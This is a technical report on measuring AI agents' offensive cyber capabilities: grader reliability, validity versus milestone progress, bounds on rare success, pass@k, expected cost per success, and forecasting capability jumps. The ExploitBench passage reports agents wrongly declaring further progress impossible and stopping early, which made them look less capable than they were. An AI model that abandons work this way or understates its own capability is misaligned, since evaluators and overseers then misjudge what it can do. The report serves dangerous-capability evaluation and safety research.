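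Simple percentages can overstate agreement between graders. In *PentestJudge* (2025), a language model's decisions about simulated attacks matched those of human judges 79% of the time. If agents had missed 80% of the requirements, a grader that always answered "not met" would have matched the human judges 80% of the time. *PentestJudge* also found that grading quality varied with the type of requirement, and that judging whether an agent stayed hidden took specialist knowledge.

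A grader can also report the correct overall success rate while misjudging individual runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a model and human judges each passed 29 of 245 attempts by computer-use agents, but they agreed on only 22 of those passes. The human judges therefore rejected about a quarter of the attempts the model passed. If an evaluation produces only one or two apparent successes, a person should check each one.

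Grading errors distort low scores most. Suppose a grader misses 10% of the milestones that an agent reaches and wrongly credits 5% of those it doesn't. An agent that really reaches 35% of milestones will score about 35%, because the two errors almost cancel out. An agent that really reaches 5% will score about 9%, nearly double the true figure.

Evaluators can look for grading errors by testing the grader on runs whose correct grade they already know. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct customer-support runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A small model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the replies were the same. When it was also given the steps and told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.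 *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) adds another safeguard by letting the grader abstain if the log contains too little evidence.

### Validity against progress

An agent can write valid commands without making progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most models in DeepRed could issue commands and inspect files, and concluded that basic tool use was not the main obstacle. The agents got stuck when they had to combine several observations or change a plan that wasn't working. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an analysis of earlier agents that attacked simulated networks. Between 47% and 90% of their commands were irrelevant to the goal, and they carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. A validity rate would count an irrelevant command as a success if it ran.

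After that analysis, the same researchers built a harness in which the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning, and specialised agents write the exact commands. Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data in 37 of 40 networks with this harness and in three with the best earlier one. The new harness helped with both planning and writing commands, so the improvement doesn't show how much each had held the model back.

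An agent can also reach milestones despite many invalid attempts. For example, it might log in on its 20th attempt to write a working login command. In AgentBoard's simulated science laboratory, fewer than a quarter of GPT-4's actions were valid, but it completed about half of the tasks.

The progress score shows whether an agent's valid commands achieved anything, which the validity rate doesn't measure. For models that almost never make invalid calls, the progress score provides most of the useful information. Reporting the validity rate as well can suggest why runs stop where they do.

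*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) counts solved challenges by difficulty and uses no milestones. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. These counts show roughly how hard a challenge the model can solve, but not where it got stuck in the others. The paper names simple syntax errors, such as invented parameters, as a common cause of failure in multi-step tasks. It suggests that the model did better at avoiding detection partly because those challenges need fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. Reporting the share of valid actions for each type of challenge would help test that explanation.

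An overall validity rate may not show whether malformed commands stopped an agent's progress. Suppose two agents always log in to the server but never get further, and 90% of each agent's commands are valid. The first sends 90 valid commands up to the login and then ten malformed ones. The second makes one mistake in every ten commands throughout. They have the same validity rate, progress score and success rate, but only the first agent's runs stop where its formatting breaks down. Evaluators can tell them apart by reporting validity separately for each stage of the task, especially the stage where most runs end.

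Neither number shows whether a run ended because the agent gave up, which can make an evaluation understate the agent's capabilities. In ExploitBench, an agent may declare that further progress is impossible and stop sending commands. With the standard harness, Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of runs by two open models ended this way before the budget ran out. They then built a harness that prompts the agent to continue, restarts it from a summary when it keeps giving up, and records its claims of impossibility as unproven. On 21 tasks, they counted the capabilities that the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro showed in at least one of three runs. Its score rose from 32.4% with the standard harness to 67.0% with the new one, under the same limit of 2,000 turns. Pooling three runs can credit a model with capabilities that it never combined in one attack, but both scores used this rule.

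## Estimating success that is too rare to observe

Milestones show where an agent's failed runs stop, but a decision about safeguards may depend on how likely the agent is to complete the whole attack. If none of ten runs succeeds, the observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be high. An agent that succeeds with probability p fails all ten independent runs with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 26%. An agent with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of ten-run tests.

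If all n runs fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bound is 3.0% after a hundred failures and 0.3% after a thousand. To show that success is rarer than one in 1,000, evaluators would need 2,995 failures in a row, which is impractical if each run takes hours.

Suppose 60 of the 100 failed runs were invalid. The upper bound on the success rate is still 3.0%, but the bound on the conditional success rate is 7.2%, because only 40 runs were valid. Both bounds apply only to the agent and harness that the evaluators tested, so the rates could exceed them with better elicitation.

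### Multiplying milestone probabilities

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate rare success in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They start with end-to-end runs, in which the agent attempts the whole task. If every run fails, they split the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order, and test each one separately. The estimate is the product

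P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete. To measure it, the evaluators start the agent with the earlier work already done, for example by a person.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task on average once in 400 runs. A hundred end-to-end runs would have a 78% chance of containing no successes, and only about five would reach the second milestone. If the evaluators instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, they should see about five successes at each. The total work is similar because each attempt covers only part of the task. In a simulation of this example, the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower than that of the end-to-end estimate.

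The method can produce very low upper bounds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a task from the DeepMind paper in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task. Forty failed end-to-end runs would give an upper bound of 8.8% at the same level. The two bounds aren't strictly comparable, since the DeepMind one is Bayesian and assumes in advance which milestone probabilities are plausible. But most of the difference comes from assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones and that their probabilities can be multiplied.

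### Counting expert help in bits

When an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs:

1. The evaluators sample several possible next actions from the model.
2. They sort these from most to least probable, according to the model.
3. An expert picks the first action on the list that would make progress. If it is in position i, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.
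4. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the task is complete.

A bit is a unit of information, and picking a less likely action takes more bits. The formula assigns the action in position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. A total of b bits therefore converts to an estimated success rate of 2^(−b).

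If an attack takes four actions and the expert picks positions 1, 1, 2 and 3, the help amounts to 1 + 1 + 2.6 + 3.6 = 8.2 bits. The estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/12, or one in 288.

### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested these methods on tasks that the agent completed often enough to let them measure the true success rate. They gave GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 ten tasks involving code, logic and arithmetic, with 100 end-to-end runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. For the later milestones, they started the agent from its own successful attempts at the previous one.

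The end-to-end runs were scored in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the correct result for every milestone in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Measured, strict | Measured, outcome | Estimate from expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
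| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one task, and that result depends on a single successful run. Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. On two of those seven, it was above by less than two percentage points, which is well within the error of 100 runs. But the milestone estimate was below the outcome rate on all ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance.

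The lowest outcome rate in the test was 3%. The results show that the milestone method can fail even when success is fairly common, but the test did not measure how large its errors are when success is as rare as one in 10,000.

### Why the estimates were too low, and when they could be too high

The milestone method leaves out every successful run that takes another route. An agent may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one or guess its result. In one maths problem, the expected solution used kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method. The error may therefore be larger for hacking, where several routes often lead to the same file.

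Multiplying milestone pass rates can also underestimate the success rate when the same cause affects every milestone. Suppose an agent understands a particular server in 5% of its runs, and it passes both milestones in those runs and neither in the rest. If the evaluators test each milestone with a fresh agent, they measure 5% for each and estimate one success in 400 runs, when the true rate is one in 20.

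The estimate can be too high if the prepared starting point is better than what the agent would produce. In the script-editing task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above both measured rates. Giving the agent a fresh token budget at each milestone could also inflate the estimate, since a real run has to complete all the milestones within one budget.

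The expert method's estimate was too low for a different reason. The method counts at least one bit per action, so each action at least halves the estimate, even when almost any action would work. The agent completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first-place choices would give (1/256). Adding enough trivial steps to an easy task gives it as many bits as a hard task, so no fixed formula can convert bits into a success rate. The method can also overestimate the chance of success at a single step. If only one of 16 sampled actions would make progress but it is listed first, the method assigns it a 50% chance.

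The same researchers also tried estimating the success rate for each step as the share of sampled actions that would make progress. This gave estimates of 98% for the doubling task, 65% for a task with a measured rate of 72%, and 24% for the freon task, compared with 58% under strict grading. The method assumes that an action the expert rejects never leads to success. It can also overestimate the success rate, because the agent continues from the best action each time.

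### Why a validity rate can't replace a milestone probability

When an agent never passes a milestone, using its validity rate as the probability of passing can greatly inflate the estimate of overall success. Suppose the true probabilities for the four milestones in the cyber range are 80%, 50%, 2% and 50%. Their product is 0.4%. If 95% of the agent's commands at the third stage are valid and the evaluators use that figure instead of 2%, the product becomes 19%, almost 50 times too high.

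Each factor in the product must be the probability of reaching the next milestone from the previous one, so a validity rate can't serve as one of the factors. Multiplying the product by the validity rate would also count malformed commands twice, because any runs that fail through them have already lowered the milestone probabilities.

When no run has succeeded, multiplying the validity rate by the success rate among valid runs doesn't help estimate the overall success rate, because both success rates are equally unknown. If every success requires a valid run, a validity rate of 40% implies only that the overall success rate is at most 40%. A hundred failed runs already give a tighter upper bound of 3.0%.

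*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives an example of a usable per-step success rate. The task is Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. Every step has a known correct move, so the researchers could sample steps at random, assume all earlier moves were right, and measure how often the model's move was correct. They used a parser that repaired common formatting errors. A legal move to the wrong peg would count as valid but not correct. A cyber range rarely has a single correct command at each step, so evaluators can't easily measure such a rate there.

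### From one attempt to many

An attacker may need only one success in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). After ten failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is still 26%, which corresponds to a pass@10 of 95%, so we can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in another ten attempts.

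If an agent succeeds in s of b runs on a task, evaluators can estimate pass@k without bias as

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of b. This is one minus the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With two successes in 100 runs, the estimate of pass@10 is 19%. The formula works only if k is no larger than b, and with no successes it gives zero for every k.

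Evaluators also need to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. If an agent always fails one task and succeeds half the time on another, its average success rate is 25%. Putting 25% into the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%, but the agent will never solve more than one of the two tasks, so the true average is about 50%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point for reasoning problems of unequal difficulty. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If its success rate had been 59% on every scenario, it would almost certainly have solved all ten given ten attempts at each.

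To predict pass@k for more attempts than they can run, evaluators need a model of how task difficulty varies. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the observed successes and failures. They also take more samples from the hardest tasks, because those determine the result when k is large. Their predictions matched results from 10,000 samples per problem more closely than those of earlier methods did. For a single task with no successes, though, the prediction would depend entirely on the task's assumed similarity to the others.

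Their method assumes that attempts are independent, which excludes agents that learn from earlier failures. An agent may also keep its progress. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance at each of four milestones and makes 100 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the task less than 0.1% of the time. If it keeps every milestone it has reached, it needs only four successes and completes the task 74% of the time. A hacker who has logged in to a server can often stay logged in, so the second case may be more realistic.

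Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the four Gemini milestones with ten failures each. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure erases all progress, and ten if the agent keeps its progress. The failed runs don't test the assumptions behind both figures, which are that there are no other routes and that the agent never does better in deployment than it does from the prepared states, even after learning from its mistakes.

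### Forecasting from more common events

Other methods measure an event where it is common and extend the trend to where it is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and used it to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

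For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific response directly from the model, without waiting for the response to appear. A network attack can succeed through too many different sequences of commands for evaluators to calculate its probability of success this way.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates a rare failure rate from conditions that make the failure more common. In its main example, an estimate from 4,096 runs was within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts from roughly 87 times as many runs. The paper attributes part of that accuracy to luck. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, an engineering method for estimating small failure probabilities. It multiplies the probabilities of increasingly severe responses, much as the milestone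 method multiplies the probabilities of stages, but it searches for new prompts at each level and needs no human-written starting points.

Evaluators could use such methods to decide which dangerous agent tasks need more runs. Before relying on the forecasts to rule out a capability, evaluators would have to check them on attacks whose success rates they can measure directly.

### Expected cost per success

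An attack with a low success rate can still be affordable. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one example, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs. Runs cost $3.81 on average, so the expected cost per success was $224.

This is an average, so an attacker with exactly $224 would have only about a 64% chance of succeeding. For a 95% chance, the attacker would need 175 runs at a total cost of about $667, which many criminals could still afford.

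The estimate is uncertain when it rests on few successes. In Irregular's second example, a model broke into further machines on a network in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run and $965 per success. One success in 24 runs would give almost exactly that rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate would then run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success would range from about $190 to $38,000.

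The cost also depends on when evaluators stop a failing run. Successful runs in the second example cost $7.15 on average, while many failed ones continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If all successful runs cost about the same, an attacker who stopped every attempt at $8 would pay at most about $190 per success. Kassianik and colleagues show this relationship by plotting the share of hacking challenges solved against a spending limit per attempt.

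An agent with a lower validity rate can be cheaper to exploit. Agents A and C from the earlier example both succeed in 10 of 100 runs, but 60 of Agent A's runs are invalid and all of Agent C's are valid. Suppose an invalid run stops after $0.20 and a valid one costs $2. Agent A then costs $9.20 per success and Agent C costs $20.

Prices also vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paid about $85 for a 100-million-token cyber range attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, DeepSeek would cost the same per success as Opus if it succeeded 1/71 as often.

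Cost can reveal a change even when two models always succeed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If no run succeeds, the expected cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they stopped. After n runs without a success, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably above a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 without a success can say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average with that harness. After spending only $2, the evaluator can rule out only costs below about 67 cents. Attackers may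 have better tools or pay less per token, so Irregular advises adding a safety margin.

Expected cost matters most when attackers can try many targets or retry without consequences. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the attack path, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more. AISI's range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to incidents, so the only loss from a failed attempt there was the time and money spent on it.

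## Why high validity with low success might, or might not, precede a jump

Safeguards take time to prepare, so when a model fails a dangerous task, its developer wants to know whether the next model will succeed. A high validity rate with a low success rate might be a warning sign, because an agent that already writes well-formed commands seems to have less left to learn.

Evaluators can test this idea only if they state it as a comparison. Suppose several models have the same success rate on the same tasks, with the same harness and token budget. The prediction is that success rates will rise more for the models with higher validity rates over a fixed period, such as six months or one new release. In the earlier example, Agents B and C both complete the task in 10% of runs, but only 10% of B's runs are valid, compared with all of C's. If the prediction is right, C's successor will improve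 more than B's.

The models need to start with equal success rates because stronger models tend to score higher on both validity and success. Comparing a strong model with a weak one would not show whether the validity rate adds any information beyond the success rate.

### Small gains over many steps

The argument for the prediction rests on how errors accumulate. If a task needs n correct steps in a row, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

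H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Chance that each step is correct | Success rate over 32 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |

Eight more percentage points of reliability per step would take an agent from a 3% success rate on a 32-step attack to more than 50%, even though 3% may look far from mastery. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) restates the rule in terms of errors, with the length of task a model can handle roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 1%, for example, increases the length from 34 steps to 69.

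Results from a real cyber range roughly fit the formula. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later found that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. Under the formula, those rates correspond to 96.3% and 98.4% reliability per step, so a gain of about two percentage points would be enough to double the success rate. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be luck. The formula also implies that the earlier version would complete about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. One likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others.

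The formula assumes that p stays constant, that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ends the task. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant by giving models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. For models that answer directly, p^n may therefore overestimate success on long tasks.

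In another version of the test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Under the formula, this fivefold difference would come from error rates of about one in 10,000 numbers for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4, both so low that either model would look perfect on a short test.

### Valid steps that are wrong

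In this argument, p is the chance that a step is correct, not that it is valid. A wrong total in the running-total test was usually still a valid output, and Sinha and colleagues checked that format errors were not the main cause of failure.

Suppose 99% of an agent's steps are valid but only 60% are correct. Over 32 steps, the agent has a 72% chance of taking only valid steps and about a 1 in 13 million chance of taking only correct ones. If every step were valid and the same share of valid steps were correct, its chance of success would still be only about 1 in 9 million.

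The two rates are related by

p = v × c,

where v is the share of steps that are valid and c is the share of valid steps that are correct. If two agents have the same p, the one with higher validity must have a lower c. Comparing models with equal success therefore tends to select high-validity models that make more wrong decisions.

The table compares two agents on a four-step task. Both get 60% of steps right, so both start with a 13% success rate. The first writes valid steps 99% of the time, and 61% of those are correct. The second writes valid steps 65% of the time, but 92% of those are correct.

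| Improvement | Success rate with 99% valid steps | Success rate with 65% valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| All steps become valid | 13% | 73% |
| Wrong decisions among valid steps fall by half | 40% | 15% |

High validity with low success should precede a jump in success if the next improvement is mainly in the agent's decisions, but not if it is mainly in formatting. Evaluators can't tell from the validity rate alone which improvement will come next. A rate near 100% has almost no room to rise, so it will look the same whether the model is one release or ten releases away from success.

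High validity removes one obstacle to task success. If a single invalid command ended the run, an agent whose commands are valid 90% of the time could complete a 32-step task in at most about 3% of runs. This limit is much weaker in a harness that allows retries.

Measuring p directly is hard because open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct action at each step. For this reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses only the final outcome to judge an agent's confidence at each step.

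### The dispute over sudden abilities

Why jumps occur partly determines whether any early measurement can warn of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that the smaller models' scores don't predict it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

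Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute most such jumps to the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a sum counts only when all L digits are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which can rise steeply while p improves gradually. They took GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems and counted wrong tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) instead of wrong answers. By this measure, the same answers improved steadily with model size. Testing on more problems also showed that the smaller models were above chance even on the strict score. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, as the p^L estimate assumes.

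Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens can give too much credit. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

Some thresholds also remain under gradual metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested three models at many points during training and compared their scores with pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability the models gave to the right answer, which can change by any amount, showed a similar threshold.

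Random differences between training runs may explain part of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes, the models split into a group that learned to add numbers longer than those in training and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but training only one model per size could show a sudden jump. The split still appeared with a continuous error score.

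Large jumps seem to be rare, at least in general ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% on a task in one step of scaling, and most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. But it warns that the choice of a smooth metric may reflect hindsight bias, because researchers often identify the metric only after the jump. Harm usually depends on the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that a smooth metric can predict that result in advance.

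The scoring explanation gives little reason to treat validity as a warning sign. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement in per-token correctness, which validity doesn't measure, since a wrong four-digit answer is still valid. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to per-token correctness is its progress score, or the share of its steps that are correct.

Even those scores can fail to predict the final jump. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, tested 20 models on questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs that took up to seven steps to solve. They fitted a trend to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the five best. The predictions were accurate at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which determines whether the answer is right, even though the last step of the zodiac questions was a simple division.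 Son and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated over the earlier steps.

### Why low validity may be closer to a jump

Formatting errors are often easy to fix, which supports the competing prediction that, among models with equal success rates, those with lower validity rates will gain more. In the chess experiments, DeepSeek-R1's score nearly doubled once helper models stopped it from forfeiting, although the helpers may have contributed some of the moves.

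Zhao and colleagues saw a jump of this kind in training. They reset the last part of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained it further on mixtures of MMLU questions and news, with 80 random starting points per mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero because they couldn't handle the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while the others consistently gave valid answers and scored at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

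Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, so most of that jump came from learning to answer in the right format. Only the models that scored above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Likewise, fixing an agent's format can raise its score only to the chance baseline, which may be close to zero on a long hacking task. Low validity suggests a coming jump only if malformed commands are masking a skill the agent already has.

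Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can help reveal such a skill. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models saved at different points in training. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of training than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues could then extrapolate back to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate when future models would beat chance without fine-tuning. In some cases the estimate was accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

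Their results don't show how much of the gain came from formatting, because fine-tuning on a task can teach both the format and the skill. To separate the two, evaluators could fine-tune an agent on harmless tasks that use the same tools and command format. If its hacking success then rises sharply, it probably already had the skill but malformed commands kept it from succeeding. If only its validity rate rises, the agent has become more like Agent C.

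Better formatting can also cause a jump without a new model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the danger that someone outside the company discovers a technique that greatly improves a model already in use, suddenly giving users access to capabilities that had not gone through safety testing. A simple program that repairs malformed commands could have that effect on a released model with low validity and hidden skill.

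### Predicting success from partial signals

Researchers have had some success using an agent's actions to predict whether a run will succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method that reads complete runs and scored 0.941 on customer-service tasks and 0.799 on software tasks. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Another method spots failing runs early and restarts them, which reduced token use by 14.6–20.4% while wrongly flagging 5% of runs.

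Part of this accuracy may come from recognising easy tasks. If agents write tidy commands and usually succeed on easy tasks, but do neither on hard ones, tidy commands will seem to predict success even if they have no effect within any one task. The paper therefore tests how well such methods distinguish successful from failed runs of the same model on the same task. Evaluators who study validity need the same control, because a validity rate averaged over many tasks can also reflect how hard those tasks are.

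*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run once a predictor is confident of the result and recording the prediction as the score. This saves money, but it is risky in a dangerous capability evaluation. If an agent succeeds once in 100 runs, a predictor that always forecasts failure is right 99% of the time but would score the only success as a failure. Evaluators could still stop runs early when testing the harness, and let every run finish when trying to rule out a capability.

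These methods predict the outcome of a run already under way. To forecast how well future models will do, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates to predict general ability and general ability to predict benchmark scores. They tested six methods by fitting them to older models and forecasting newer ones. On leading models, the best method had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast from the release date alone. They predicted that the best agents would score 55% on Cybench by January 2026 with a simple harness, and 66% with better elicitation.

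None of the six forecasting methods uses a validity rate. Validity would be useful as a warning only if adding it made their forecasts more accurate. If it merely rises along with general ability, a developer could forecast from general ability alone.

### A test that could separate the predictions

A good test would start with pairs of models that have about the same success rate and clearly different validity rates on the same tasks. Evaluators would then measure success again under two conditions:

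- the same models in a harness that repairs formatting without making any decisions for the agent;
- each model's successor in the original harness.

Repairing the format of malformed commands shows how much they lowered the success rate. Testing the successors shows which models improved more, whatever the cause. The table lists the main possible results.

| Gain after repairing the format | Gain with the next model | Conclusion |
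|---|---|---|
| Small for both groups | Larger for high-validity models | High validity precedes a jump |
| Larger for low-validity models | Larger for low-validity models | Low validity precedes a jump |
| Larger for low-validity models | Larger for high-validity models | Better elicitation and new models produce different jumps |
| Small for both groups | About the same for both groups | Validity does not help to predict a jump |

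The limits on each run need to stay the same, because a larger budget can produce a jump by itself. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59%. If a new model also received a larger budget, evaluators might attribute an improvement to its validity rate when the larger budget caused it.

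Each model needs many runs, since 10 successes in 100 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Two models that appear equal may therefore differ widely, and the one that was unlucky in the first test will tend to show a larger gain in the second. Tasks that every model fails are even less suitable, because models that all score zero can still differ greatly. The evaluators also need enough pairs of models. With ten pairs, one group would come out ahead in at least nine only about 2% of the time if validity had no effect.

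Developers also release models after different lengths of time and with different amounts of extra training. To allow for this, evaluators could forecast each successor's success rate from the time between releases and the earlier model's success rate, progress score and general ability. They would then add the validity rate and check whether the forecasts become more accurate for models they had not used to fit the method. As with baselines, they should decide how to count valid actions and how large a gain counts as a jump before seeing the results.

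Some of the necessary data already exists. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the results of 497 combinations of model and harness on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including cybersecurity. But its dataset averages only 1.2 attempts per combination and task, so researchers would have to compare success over groups of tasks. They would also need the original logs to count invalid actions, because the dataset labels each attempt only as a success or a failure.

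Finding suitable pairs may be the hardest part, since recent models rarely make invalid calls with familiar tools. Evaluators could use older models whose successors are already available, or give current models unfamiliar tools. Testing older models would produce results sooner, but using unfamiliar tools would better match the conditions of many dangerous capability evaluations.

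## What happened after models scored high on validity and low on success

Two benchmarks have run long enough to help show what happened after models scored high on validity and low on success. MLE-bench has reported both rates for a series of agents since 2024. AISI has tested successive models on The Last Ones, although the results count completed steps, not valid commands.

### MLE-bench from 2024 to 2026

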